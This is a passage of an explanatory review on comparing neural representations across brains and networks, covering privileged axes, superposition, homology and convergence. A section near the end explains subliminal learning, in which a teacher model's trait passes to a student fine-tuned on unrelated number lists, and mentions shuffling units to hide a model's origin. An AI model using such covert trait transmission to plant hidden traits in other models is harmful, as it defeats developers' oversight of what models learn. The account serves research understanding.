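The 0.7 between A and E illustrates a general problem with unit-matching scores. Some partner always correlates fairly well with a given unit, so a score means little until it is compared with the score of the same system after a random rotation. If the original units match no better than the rotated ones, the choice of axes was arbitrary. If they match better, researchers say the system has privileged axes, which are directions, typically those of single units, that are not interchangeable with others in that system.

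Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for privileged axes in several brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on images or sounds. They found axes that were consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. Their measures also distinguished models that standard scores had rated about equally good fits to the brain. Wu and colleagues found that soft matching separated families of vision models by 3.59 standard deviations, almost as well as RSA and CKA did.

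In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models from six families. They compared the models with two kinds of target, another language model and the brain activity of people reading the same sentences in a scanner, taken from regions that respond selectively to language. They used some of the sentences to find the best-matching unit in a language model for each unit of the target, then measured the correlation on the rest. They then rotated the language model's activity step by step and repeated the matching.

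| Target | Average correlation, original units | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units of another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original units did better for all twelve models on both sets of brain data, and for all twelve pairs of models. So the preference is real but small. More than nine tenths of the correlation between two language models remains after a random rotation, so the 0.27 mostly reflects geometry.

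de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the highest possible score, and for every model and target it beat the original units, in most cases by a wide margin. They call the axes "partially canonical". In vision and hearing, by their account of the work of Khosla and colleagues, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation. One explanation they offer is that a language model has to use the same units for grammar, word meaning and much else, which leaves less room for units with one clear job.

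The preference for the original axes seems to be mostly learned. de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in their random seed, and followed them through training. The advantage of the original axes was 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. When they fitted simple readouts for properties such as grammatical correctness, the weight was more concentrated in a few units with the original axes than after any random rotation. This agrees with Khosla and colleagues' finding that privileged axes need fewer active units and less wiring.

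Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to test the benefit directly in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the units of a reference network and others for avoiding a match. At every layer, the matching networks classified better. However, the reward was based on a soft-matching score, which also falls when the geometry changes. The networks that avoided a match may therefore have lost useful geometry as well as useful axes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the axes.

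An ordinary encoding model would fail to detect any of this, since its score does not change when the network's axes are rotated. *A case for sparse positive alignment of neural systems* examined brain regions selective for faces and for scenes, and found that typical encoding analyses did not distinguish a model whose axes aligned with the brain's from one whose axes did not.

### When mixed features hide a match

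Low unit-matching scores are also hard to interpret, because many units respond to several unrelated things, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is a form of compression in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. This works as long as few features are present at once.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much superposition lowers a matching score when two systems hold the same features. If a unit in one system responds to a single feature, and its best partner in the other mixes $n$ independent features in equal parts, the two correlate at $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. If both systems mix features in pairs, but one pairs them as (1, 2),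 (3, 4) and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5), the best partners correlate at 0.5.

Small networks trained to compress 64 artificial features behaved this way. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of them from different random starting points and could read from the weights which unit carried which feature. For the features that both networks in a pair had kept, almost every unit correlated below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activity with many more units, only a few of them active at a time. Matching these new units instead of the original ones raised the matching score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units, but lowered it for networks with 8, probably because those had too few features in common.

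The results for full-sized image networks were mixed. Unmixing raised the match between two copies of a vision transformer at both layers tested. For a convolutional network, it raised the match at a deep layer but lowered it at an intermediate one. It also improved linear prediction of a person's higher visual areas, by 13.9% for the convolutional network and 3.5% for the transformer. But nobody knows the true features of such networks, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may have built new features that predict well instead of recovering existing ones. When they used autoencoders on both sides of a regression, scores mostly fell below those of the raw units.

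Geometric scores can also fall when systems store more features than they have units. A system with two units can't put three features at right angles, so some must overlap. If features 1 and 2 overlap in one system and features 2 and 3 in another, inputs that are close together in the first may be far apart in the second. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas in which RSA, linear CKA and linear regression scores depend on these overlaps as well as on the features themselves. A low score on any of these measures is therefore weak evidence that two systems represent different things. If two systems match only after unmixing, they share a set of features, but their units may still have nothing in common.

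Privileged axes don't require units with a single clear meaning, though, because two networks could learn units that respond to the same mixture of features. De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit can respond to several unrelated features and still recur from one system to the next.

### The same RSA with differently organised units

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) tested how changing a network's units affects geometric similarity scores. The researchers trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, twenty in the ordinary way and twenty with an extra penalty. The penalty pushed units that preferred the same digit to respond alike, which made the units specialise. Accuracy was about 98.5% in both groups.

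Bertram and colleagues described how the units were organised by treating each unit as a point positioned by its responses to the inputs, whereas RSA treats each input as a point positioned by the units' responses. The units formed one continuous cloud in the ordinary networks and one clump per digit in the others. To compare the shapes of two such clouds, the researchers used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which uses only the distances within each cloud, and rescaled it so that 1 means the same shape. They scored both groups of networks against the ordinary ones.

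| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (variance explained) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how the units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The differences in the first three rows are not statistically significant, but those in the other two rows are. By RSA or CKA, a network full of specialists is as similar to an ordinary network as another ordinary network is. Yet its units can't completely match the ordinary network's units one to one, because then the two clouds would have the same shape.

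The reverse does not hold, because the measure compares only shapes and could pair a clump of units that prefer the digit 3 with a clump that prefers 7. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case in a large model trained to predict activity in the visual cortex of mice. The units at the model's output form a smooth continuum, as cells in the mouse's primary visual cortex do, but the responses of individual units over time don't resemble those of the cells.

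The digit experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about networks in general. The coarse division into ten digits may keep RSA and CKA high however the individual units respond, as the division between dogs and cars did in the earlier example. The task is also so easy that a network can solve it in many ways. On a harder task, a penalty like this one might reduce accuracy or change the geometry.

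### A theorem that ties axes to hard tasks

The main opposing argument is based on that last possibility. Daniel Yamins and the philosopher Rosa Cao had proposed the contravariance principle, that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more alike any two solutions will be. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned this into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They conclude that for hard enough tasks, a linear match implies a match between single units.

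The reason is that most networks apply a fixed rule to each unit separately before one layer passes its activity to the next, a step that the measures so far have left out. A common rule, ReLU, replaces negative responses with zero. It leaves system A unchanged, because A has no negative responses, but it changes the responses of E's first unit from 0, 2.12, −2.83, −0.71 to 0, 2.12, 0, 0.

Inputs 1 and 4 are opposite corners of A's rectangle, and so are inputs 2 and 3. Any weighted sum of A's units, with or without a constant added, must therefore have the same total over inputs 1 and 4 as over inputs 2 and 3. After the rule, E's first unit totals 0 over one pair and 2.12 over the other, so no linear map from A can reproduce it, even though the two systems differed only by a rotation before the rule. A next layer that takes this unit as input will usually have the same mismatch. If two networks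 match linearly both before and after such a step, their axes must already have been aligned.

In the theorem, two networks have an exact linear match at two adjacent layers. A unit counts as used if some of the task's inputs push it above zero and others below, and if the next layer reads it. Let $d$ be the number of units in the first network's layer, and $m$ the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design could solve the task to the required standard. Then

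$$\text{fraction of units with an exact partner}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}$$

where a partner may differ by a scaling factor. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 60, then at least 60 of them have a partner of their own in the other network. The theorem says nothing about the other 40. If the task needs all 100, linear similarity and coordinate identity coincide.

Real matches are never exact, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. Write $e$ for the combined error of the linear fits at the two layers, with the first weighted by the size of the connections between them, and $\theta$ for how closely a unit must resemble its partner to count:

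$$\text{fraction matched to accuracy }\theta\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}-\frac{e^2}{\kappa(\theta)^2\,d}$$

The constant $\kappa$ depends on the kind of network and on $\theta$. In the layer of 100, an error of five times $\kappa$ lowers the bound by 0.25, which leaves 35 units. At about 7.7 times $\kappa$, the bound reaches zero and no longer guarantees any matches. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated $\kappa$ for any standard network, so nobody can yet use the formula to convert a regression score into a number of matched units.

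A further theorem requires a match at only the last layer, rather than at two adjacent layers. It applies to minimal networks, in which no unit duplicates the work of others. If two such networks match linearly at their last layer, their units also match in the earlier layers, with exceptions that would have zero probability if the weights were chosen at random. Training does not choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it tends to produce the exceptions, though they see no reason why it should.

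They infer that the search for the right similarity measure is "a bit moot". But they also say that RSA and CKA can still mislead on hard tasks, because both are sensitive to duplicate units. For example, a system with four copies of A's first unit and one copy of A's second has a perfect match in A for each of its units. But its distances are the same as system C's, so its RSA with A is only 0.5. Matching units guarantee matching geometry only when both systems contain each unit in the same proportion.

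The theory also predicts that, among models that perform well, linear regression will track behaviour better than RSA or CKA does. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but Yamins and Nayebi reply that the theory doesn't apply to many of the models in that comparison, because they had random weights or performed poorly.

### Do the assumptions hold for brains?

The theorem requires a lossless linear match, so each system must be fully predictable from the other. Muzellec and Kar's forward and reverse regressions showed that current image networks fail this requirement in both directions. Even two networks with the same design meet it only roughly. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce a comparison of two copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained from different random starting points. The copies predict each other well before each nonlinear step, much less well after it, and well again at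 the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi take this as a sign that the units are in use. It also means that the axes agree only partly, because ReLU would have preserved the match if each unit had an exact partner with the same sign.

Adjacent layers are hard to find in a brain. The theorem covers one linear step followed by one rule applied to each unit, but signals between two areas of visual cortex pass through several stages of cells and also travel back. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version for networks of different depths and expect the argument to extend to recurrent networks. Scanner data pose a more basic problem, because each voxel, the small block of tissue that a scanner measures, averages over many cells, and no threshold acts on that average. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect voxels to match one to one. Something else must contribute to the consistent axes that Khosla and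 colleagues find in scanner data, perhaps the grouping of similar cells in neighbouring tissue.

Yamins and Nayebi argue that the ratio $m/d$ is probably not small for artificial networks, since larger models keep performing better and so must be using their extra units. They suggest measuring it by pruning units or narrowing layers. The evidence for brains is thin. In their work with the digit networks, Bertram and colleagues also took small samples of cells recorded from the retina and visual cortex of mice. About 5% of the cells, if well chosen, came close to the full population's score on nearly every measure, and for RSA and CKA even a random 5% was enough. This may reflect the scores more than heavy redundancy in the mouse, because the stimuli were a limited set of gratings, moving patterns and natural scenes, and an animal needs its visual system for far more than telling those apart.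 Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because spare activity uses energy, but they list the question as open.

The theory can also be tested in language models. Most are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. No rule acts on the stream's units one by one, so the theorem does not give the stream privileged axes. Yet de Varda and colleagues found their small but consistent preference there. They suspect the cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, or units elsewhere in the layer that pass on their own axes. If either is right, axes can line up for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task, so a shared axis is not by itself evidence that the task allowed only one solution.

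The theorem explains why axes should line up in networks that meet its conditions, and it gives researchers a good reason to look for matching units when the task is hard. Researchers still cannot use it to infer matching units in a brain from a regression score.

### Two brains, one brain over time, and the fly

Comparisons between human brains show how demanding a one-to-one match between coordinates is. In 2011, James Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment, a method for comparing the brains of people who had watched the same film. Aligning brains by anatomy alone matches fine patterns of activity poorly, so hyperalignment uses Procrustes rotations to bring each person's voxel patterns into a common space. A classifier trained on other people's data in that space can recognise what a new person is looking at far better than one trained on anatomically aligned data.

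This success is good evidence that the people share geometry, but it doesn't show whether they also share axes, because the rotation mixes the voxels before the comparison. The rotation would work equally well if each voxel had an exact partner elsewhere in the other brain, since a reordering is also a rotation. To separate these possibilities, a researcher can allow only reorderings and measure how much of the improvement remains, or apply the random-rotation test. Khosla and colleagues used that kind of test and found axes that are consistent between individuals.

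Even when the units are the same cells in the same animal, the match between them can fade over time. Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported in 2017 that cells in the parietal cortex of mice changed what they responded to over several weeks, while the mice continued to perform a familiar maze task well. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Its extent varies between brain areas and kinds of stimulus, and in some areas the relations between the population's responses to different inputs are more stable than the responses of single cells. A researcher can hardly demand that a model's units match a mouse's cells better than those cells match their own earlier responses, so the fair ceiling for a unit-matching score is the animal's score against itself over a comparable interval.

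Drift counts against privileged axes only if each cell comes to respond to a new mixture, in which case soft matching between the two dates falls while RSA may not. If cells instead exchange roles, the population keeps the same set of response profiles, and soft matching stays high because it allows reordering. Comparing each cell with its earlier self does not distinguish these two cases.

In the fruit fly, researchers can match each unit in a model to a cell before they record any neural activity, because electron microscopy has produced a connectome, a map of the fly's nerve cells and their connections. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used it to build Flyvision, a network model of the fly's visual system with 64 types of cell wired as they are in the animal. Each unit stands for an identified cell. They trained the network to detect motion and never fitted it to neural recordings.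 The trained model reproduced much of what physiologists had measured, including the stronger response of certain cells to one direction of motion.

In the fly model, the wiring determines which unit corresponds to which cell, so similar responses are independent evidence that the model is right about those cells. Soft matching instead pairs units because their responses are similar, so that similarity is partly a product of the search, and researchers have to check it on new inputs and against random rotations. Units in two networks trained from the same starting weights also have known counterparts. Geometric scores such as RSA and CKA don't use this knowledge. Both scores stayed high whether Bertram and colleagues sampled Flyvision's units from across the whole range of response types or from a few local groups. Monkey cortex has no comparable list of individually identified cells, so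 researchers can still find a partner for a model's unit there only by searching for similar responses.

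## Common origin: what homology means and why similarity does not prove it

Even a unit-by-unit match between two systems does not show how the match arose. Inheritance is one possible explanation. Biologists call a trait in two lineages homologous if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and analogous, or convergent, if it arose separately in each. A human arm and a whale's flipper are homologous, although they look different and do different jobs. Birds and insects both use wings to fly, but their wings evolved separately and so are analogous.

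The anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue in 1843 as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". He wrote before Darwin, and his definition did not mention ancestry. *On the hodological criterion for homology* (2015) recounts that evolutionists later redefined the term as sameness due to common descent. Nobody can observe the inheritance, so biologists still have to infer it from the traits themselves.

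### How biologists infer common descent

In 1952 the zoologist Adolf Remane set out three criteria for homology that biologists still use. Homologous parts tend to have the same position relative to their neighbours. They share structural details that their function does not explain. And a series of intermediate forms, living or fossil, can connect parts that look very different. Two bones in the human middle ear, for example, are homologous with bones of the reptile jaw joint, and fossils show the stages between them. Many biologists add development as a fourth criterion, because homologous parts often grow from the same region of the embryo.

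These criteria can conflict. The embryologist Gavin de Beer argued in 1971 that homologous structures can grow from different parts of the embryo and in response to different signals. He also thought that comparing genes could not show whether traits are homologous, because the same genes can control traits that are not homologous, and different genes can control traits that are.

Whether two traits are homologous also depends on the level of comparison, so a claim of homology must name both the trait and the level. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, because both animals descend from a four-limbed ancestor, but analogous as wings, because that ancestor could not fly. *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* (Figdor, 2022) gives the example of Pax-6, a gene that mammals and flies inherited from a common ancestor. The gene has a key role in building the eyes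 of both, but the eyes themselves are not homologous.

Similarity does count as evidence of common descent, and how much it counts depends on how likely the same similarity would be without it:

$$\frac{P(\text{common origin}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{separate origins}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{common origin})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{separate origins})}\times\frac{P(\text{common origin})}{P(\text{separate origins})}$$

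Suppose common origin and separate origins seem equally likely at first, and a match has a probability of 0.9 given common origin. If any animal with the same task would need the trait, the match might have a probability of 0.6 given separate origins. It then raises the probability of common origin only from 50% to 60%. If the trait makes no difference to the task, and the probability of a match given separate origins is 0.01, the same match raises the probability of common origin to about 99%. For the same reason, a teacher who suspects copying looks at the wrong answers that two pupils share.

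A high RSA score between two visual systems is usually closer to the first case. Both systems have to tell apart many of the same objects, which can lead them to arrange those objects similarly whatever the systems' origin.

### Similar circuits in birds and mammals

Birds and mammals are a difficult case. Both have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals it includes the neocortex, a sheet with six layers, while much of the bird pallium consists of clusters of cells in the dorsal ventricular ridge. Yet in both, sensory signals pass through three kinds of neuron. Input cells receive the signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and send them to integrator cells, which pass them to output cells that project to other parts of the brain. Harvey Karten noticed this resemblance in the 1960s and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a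 common ancestor, as *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* describes.

That ancestor lived about 320 million years ago. In 2025, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tested Karten's conclusion by studying how the circuits form in the embryo, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. (Amniotes are the group that contains mammals, birds and reptiles.) They injected chick embryos at several ages with a chemical that marks dividing cells, which showed when each neuron had formed, and compared the order with the known order in mammals. They also examined the hyperpallium, a second part of the bird brain that contains a three-stage circuit.

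| | Mammalian neocortex | Chick dorsal ventricular ridge | Chick hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region of the embryo | Dorsal pallium | Ventral pallium | Dorsal pallium |
| First neurons of the circuit | Output cells | Input cells | No fixed order |
| Last neurons to form | Integrator cells | Mostly cells outside the circuit | No fixed order |

In mammals, the ventral pallium mostly produces the amygdala and part of the olfactory cortex. The bird hyperpallium does come from the same region as the neocortex, but when its neurons form does not predict their roles. In geckos, output cells formed first in one circuit, as in mammals, and input cells formed first in the other, as in the bird's ridge. The gecko result is based on only two or three embryos at each age.

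Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also measured gene activity in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early, and grouped the cells from both species by similar gene activity. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which carry signals through the circuit, came almost entirely from one species. This was not true of any of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which dampen the firing of other neurons.

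Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately, but say their methods "cannot definitively rule out homology". Their conclusion assumes that a trait inherited from a common ancestor keeps its developmental programme. They support this with the cerebellum, whose circuits form in the same order in several amniotes, but De Beer's examples count against the assumption as a general rule. The common ancestor could already have had the circuit, and its development could have changed later in one or both lineages. They consider this less likely, partly because nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians, and an early report of one in fish did not hold up.

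*On the hodological criterion for homology* defends the opposite approach. (Hodology is the study of neural pathways.) It argues that an adult brain structure is defined by its connections, so connections should also decide which structures are homologous. By this test, the similar wiring counts strongly in favour of homology. But the paper also counts traits that evolved in parallel in two lineages as homologous, whether or not their last common ancestor had them. Homology in that sense no longer implies common descent, so the two papers disagree partly about what the word means. Evidence could settle the other part of the disagreement, which is whether the ancestor had a three-stage circuit.

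Other work suggests different answers for different levels. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* compared chickens with mice and reptiles and found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with other amniotes, while excitatory types outside the hippocampal region have diverged. An exception is the mesopallium, a part of the bird pallium whose neurons have gene activity like that of neurons in the deep layers of mammalian cortex. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* found the same match by comparing the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type.

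The chicken atlas also shows that cells with different origins can converge within a single brain, so similar gene activity does not prove common origin. The hyperpallium and part of the dorsal ventricular ridge grow from different regions of the embryo, but their gene activity becomes more alike late in development.

Some researchers think the ancestor had more of the mammalian cell types than these results suggest. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, based on data from chickens and turtles, proposes that the ancestor already had several of the neuron types now found in particular layers of the neocortex, and that their arrangement later diverged in birds and mammals. If so, the cell types are homologous, but the layers evolved only in mammals.

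Marco Grillo, one of Rueda-Alaña's co-authors, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The comparison fits well because in both cases separate histories produced similar working parts from inherited material. An RSA score between a bird's visual responses and a mammal's could not have revealed those histories, because it depends only on what the finished circuits do.

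### What the match between monkeys and humans added

Monkeys and humans are much closer relatives, and the best-known case of matching geometry between species comes from their inferior temporal cortex. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, used 92 photographs of isolated objects, including faces, bodies, animals, plants and tools. The monkey data were responses of 674 single cells in two animals. The human data were scans of four people, limited to the 316 inferior temporal voxels that responded most strongly to objects in separate runs.

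They used RSA, measuring dissimilarity as one minus the correlation. Over the 4,186 pairs of photographs, the dissimilarities of the two species correlated at 0.49. Both brains separated animate from inanimate objects, and faces from bodies among the animate ones. They also agreed on finer differences, as the dissimilarities correlated at 0.51 within the animate objects and 0.20 within the inanimate ones.

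The researchers had not picked cells or voxels to improve the match, so that kind of selection can't explain it. They had picked the area, though, and earlier studies had identified the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys and humans as counterparts from its place in the cortex and its broad response to objects. The case for homology came from those studies and from the close evolutionary relationship between the two species.

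The comparison also showed that the two areas emphasise many of the same distinctions. Homology alone would not guarantee this, because inherited parts can take on new uses, as the jaw bones did. Kriegeskorte and colleagues propose that primates may share a common code, shaped by evolution and individual development, but their data cannot separate these two influences. A monkey and a person could inherit a tendency to separate faces from other objects, or each could learn it from seeing faces throughout life.

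The score would also have been a poor guide to which areas are counterparts. Within the human brain, the dissimilarities in the inferior temporal cortex correlated at 0.38 with those in the early visual cortex, a different area with a different job. This figure is not strictly comparable with the one between species, because the human areas were measured in the same people with the same scanner, while the comparison between species also spanned two recording methods. But it shows that areas can correlate this strongly without being homologous.

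The division between animate and inanimate objects is more specific. It was strong in the inferior temporal cortex and weak or absent in early visual cortex, and none of the simple image models in the study reproduced it. But image networks trained to recognise objects, which share no ancestor with either species, have since developed a similar geometry.

The dissimilarities among 12 human faces did not correlate between humans and monkeys (−0.05), and those among 12 animal faces did not correlate reliably (0.12). With only 66 pairs in each set, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation. In a further exploratory analysis, the human brain distinguished human faces more strongly than the monkey brain did. That difference, if real, is not evidence against homology, because an inherited area can specialise in the faces that matter most to each species.

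Similar geometry would be stronger evidence of homology if researchers searched the whole brain for it instead of choosing the area first. The inference would gain further support if the best match for a human area lay where anatomy predicts, and if species on intermediate branches of the family tree showed the same pattern. *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog* takes part of this approach. The researchers moved a small sphere through the brains of dogs and people and ran RSA at each location, using pictures of dogs, humans and inanimate objects. Their title calls the areas functionally analogous, which does not imply that dogs and humans inherited them from a common ancestor.

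### Can a network be homologous to a brain?

A trained network and a visual cortex have no common ancestor that had the representation they share, so the match between them is not homology in the biologist's sense, however high the similarity score.

Human designers do borrow from brains, though, and then part of the similarity has a common source. Kunihiko Fukushima based his neocognitron of 1980, a forerunner of convolutional networks, on what physiologists had found in the visual cortex of cats. The fly model Flyvision has wiring copied from the animal. Something comparable happens when a gene passes directly from one species to another, as it often does between bacteria. Geneticists call the copies xenologues. Such copying explains only the parts that someone copied. Fukushima's design explains why units in an early layer respond to small patches of an image, but it does not explain why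 a late layer of a trained network separates animals from tools.

Philosophers have extended homology from organs to mental abilities. Figdor, for example, thinks that scientists should decide whether two species have the same cognitive ability by tracing its descent, as biologists do with organs, rather than by how much it resembles the human version. She distinguishes a character, the inherited trait that stays the same across species, from a phenotype, the form it takes in one of them. A narwhal's tusk and a human canine tooth are very different phenotypes of one character. An artificial network's representation does not belong to such a lineage, so on her account even a perfect resemblance would not make it the same character as a human one.

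In *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, Krickel and Goddu offer a definition of homology that looks easier to apply to networks because it includes learning. They build on work by James DiFrisco, Alan Love and Günter Wagner, who explain a trait's stability by the developmental mechanism that produces it. Krickel and Goddu count two cognitive abilities as homologous if the same mechanism of this kind produces both. The mechanism must be necessary for the ability, so that no other mechanism could replace it, and it tends to persist across lineages.

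Krickel and Goddu's example is human syntax and birdsong. Children need to hear speech and then babble, while young songbirds need to hear adult song and then practise a rough version of it. The cells involved are also similar in some ways. Krickel and Goddu think these similarities are not yet enough to decide the case, because nobody has identified all the necessary parts of either mechanism.

An advocate of machine homology could argue that some networks and infants also learn by the same mechanism, for example by predicting what they will see next. Supporting this argument would require evidence about how the ability develops, such as which experiences it requires and what happens when one component of learning is missing. Comparing representations after learning does not provide that evidence. If the mechanism must also be one that evolution conserved across lineages, no network qualifies,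 however it learns. Without that condition, the claim is still interesting, but it is about shared learning mechanisms rather than descent.

### Structure that language models inherit from text

Language models are a harder case, because people wrote most of their training data. A model may put "whale" close to "shark" because its training text often mentions the two together, and people write that way partly because their own minds connect them. If the model's geometry then matches a reader's brain activity, the model and the reader did not acquire that structure independently.

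Whether a language model and a person share a common origin also depends on the level being compared. The model's English literally descends from human English. Linguists trace the English "father" and the German "Vater" to one ancestral word, and a model that uses "father" continues that line, much as a child does after learning the word from its parents. But training built the model's patterns of activity anew because they were useful for predicting text, and nobody copied them from a brain. The text carries traces of its writers' thinking only where that thinking affected their choice of words.

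The most accurate description is cultural transmission, which differs from both biological inheritance and independent invention. It also occurs in image networks, to a lesser extent. People sort the training photographs into categories, and the network learns from these labels which differences matter to people, so its agreement with human judgements is partly learned from them.

Researchers can test how much of a match depends on the text by training copies of a model on altered text, in which whales appear mostly alongside bats, and checking whether the geometry changes with it. If it does, the model learned that geometry from how people write. Researchers could also compare language models with networks that learned from unlabelled video, since any structure found in both could not come from text alone. Such a result would still not explain why separate systems converge.

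### Models that do share an ancestor

Some artificial networks do share a common ancestor. Developers often take an existing general-purpose network, called a base model, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset. Two models fine-tuned from the same base start as exact copies and then change separately, which is close to descent with modification. Each unit usually keeps its position in the network, so its counterpart in the other model is known.

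This makes it possible to trace ancestry from the weights. Sally Zhu, Percy Liang and colleagues introduced an exact test in 2025. If a network starts from random weights, the order of its units within a layer is arbitrary. A researcher can shuffle the units and their connections together without changing what the network does, and the shuffled network was just as likely to result from training as the original. The test measures how well the weights of two models match position by position, then repeats the measurement with many shuffled copies of one of them. If the models are unrelated, the true order has no advantage. With 99 shuffled copies, the chance that it beats them all is

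$$p=\frac{1}{99+1}=0.01$$

Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 public language models and correctly identified every related pair. A shared order of units is good evidence of common origin because the order serves no function. Similar training data or a similar task can lead two networks to represent the same things, but cannot put their units in the same order.

RSA and CKA ignore the order of the units, so they discard any evidence of common origin in that order. They can still help to trace models, as Jie Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 with REEF, which uses CKA to check whether one language model derives from another. Shuffling a model's units to hide its origin does not change the CKA score. But unrelated models can also score highly, so a suspected copy has to score higher than independently trained models do on the same inputs.

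A shared base can also affect what one model learns from another. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and the researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on those lists. The lists never mention cats, but the student may name the cat as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and that a later group found it in Gemma 3, also an open model.

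When Cloud and colleagues paired different models as teacher and student, the trait mostly failed to pass. The main exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they report began from the same starting weights. They also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Let the teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let a small change $\delta_T$ give the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, the outputs of the two models then differ by about $J\delta_T$, where $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\alpha$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

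$$\delta_S=\alpha J^\top J\,\delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_S\cdot\delta_T=\alpha\lVert J\delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge 0$$

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, and usually move towards them, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text, so the theorem helps explain the effect but doesn't predict its size.

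*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. If that explanation is right for language models, a trait may fail to pass between two of them because of the training method, and the failure would then be weak evidence about their ancestry. However, Cloud and colleagues also found a similar effect in small digit classifiers trained without LoRA. A student trained only to copy some of its teacher's irrelevant outputs, on images of pure noise, could then recognise many digits, provided that both had the same starting weights.

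Shared ancestry also reduces how much a set of matches can prove. Figdor notes that biologists do not treat related species as independent data points, because relatives may share a trait through inheritance. Likewise, if ten models fine-tuned from one base model all match the same brain area, the result is closer to one case of similarity than to ten.

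## Do capable systems converge on one representation?

Networks with no common ancestor can also converge on similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are all approaching a "shared statistical model of reality", and that they get closer to it as they become larger and more capable.

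The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph of an event and a sentence about it are two shadows of the same thing. A network that learned enough from either kind of data, or modality, would learn to represent the world that produced both.

### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks. Those that performed well on more visual tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures closest to it in the vision network, and for its caption, the ten other captions closest to it in the language model. The score, called mutual nearest-neighbour agreement, is the average share of the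 two lists that match:

$$m_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^X(i)$ is the list of the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in system $X$. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16. Unrelated systems would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement reduced by noise or poor agreement with major differences.

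"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few (the contravariance principle again), larger networks can come closer to the best available solution, and training favours simple solutions. The paper also works out an idealised case to find what the common solution might be.

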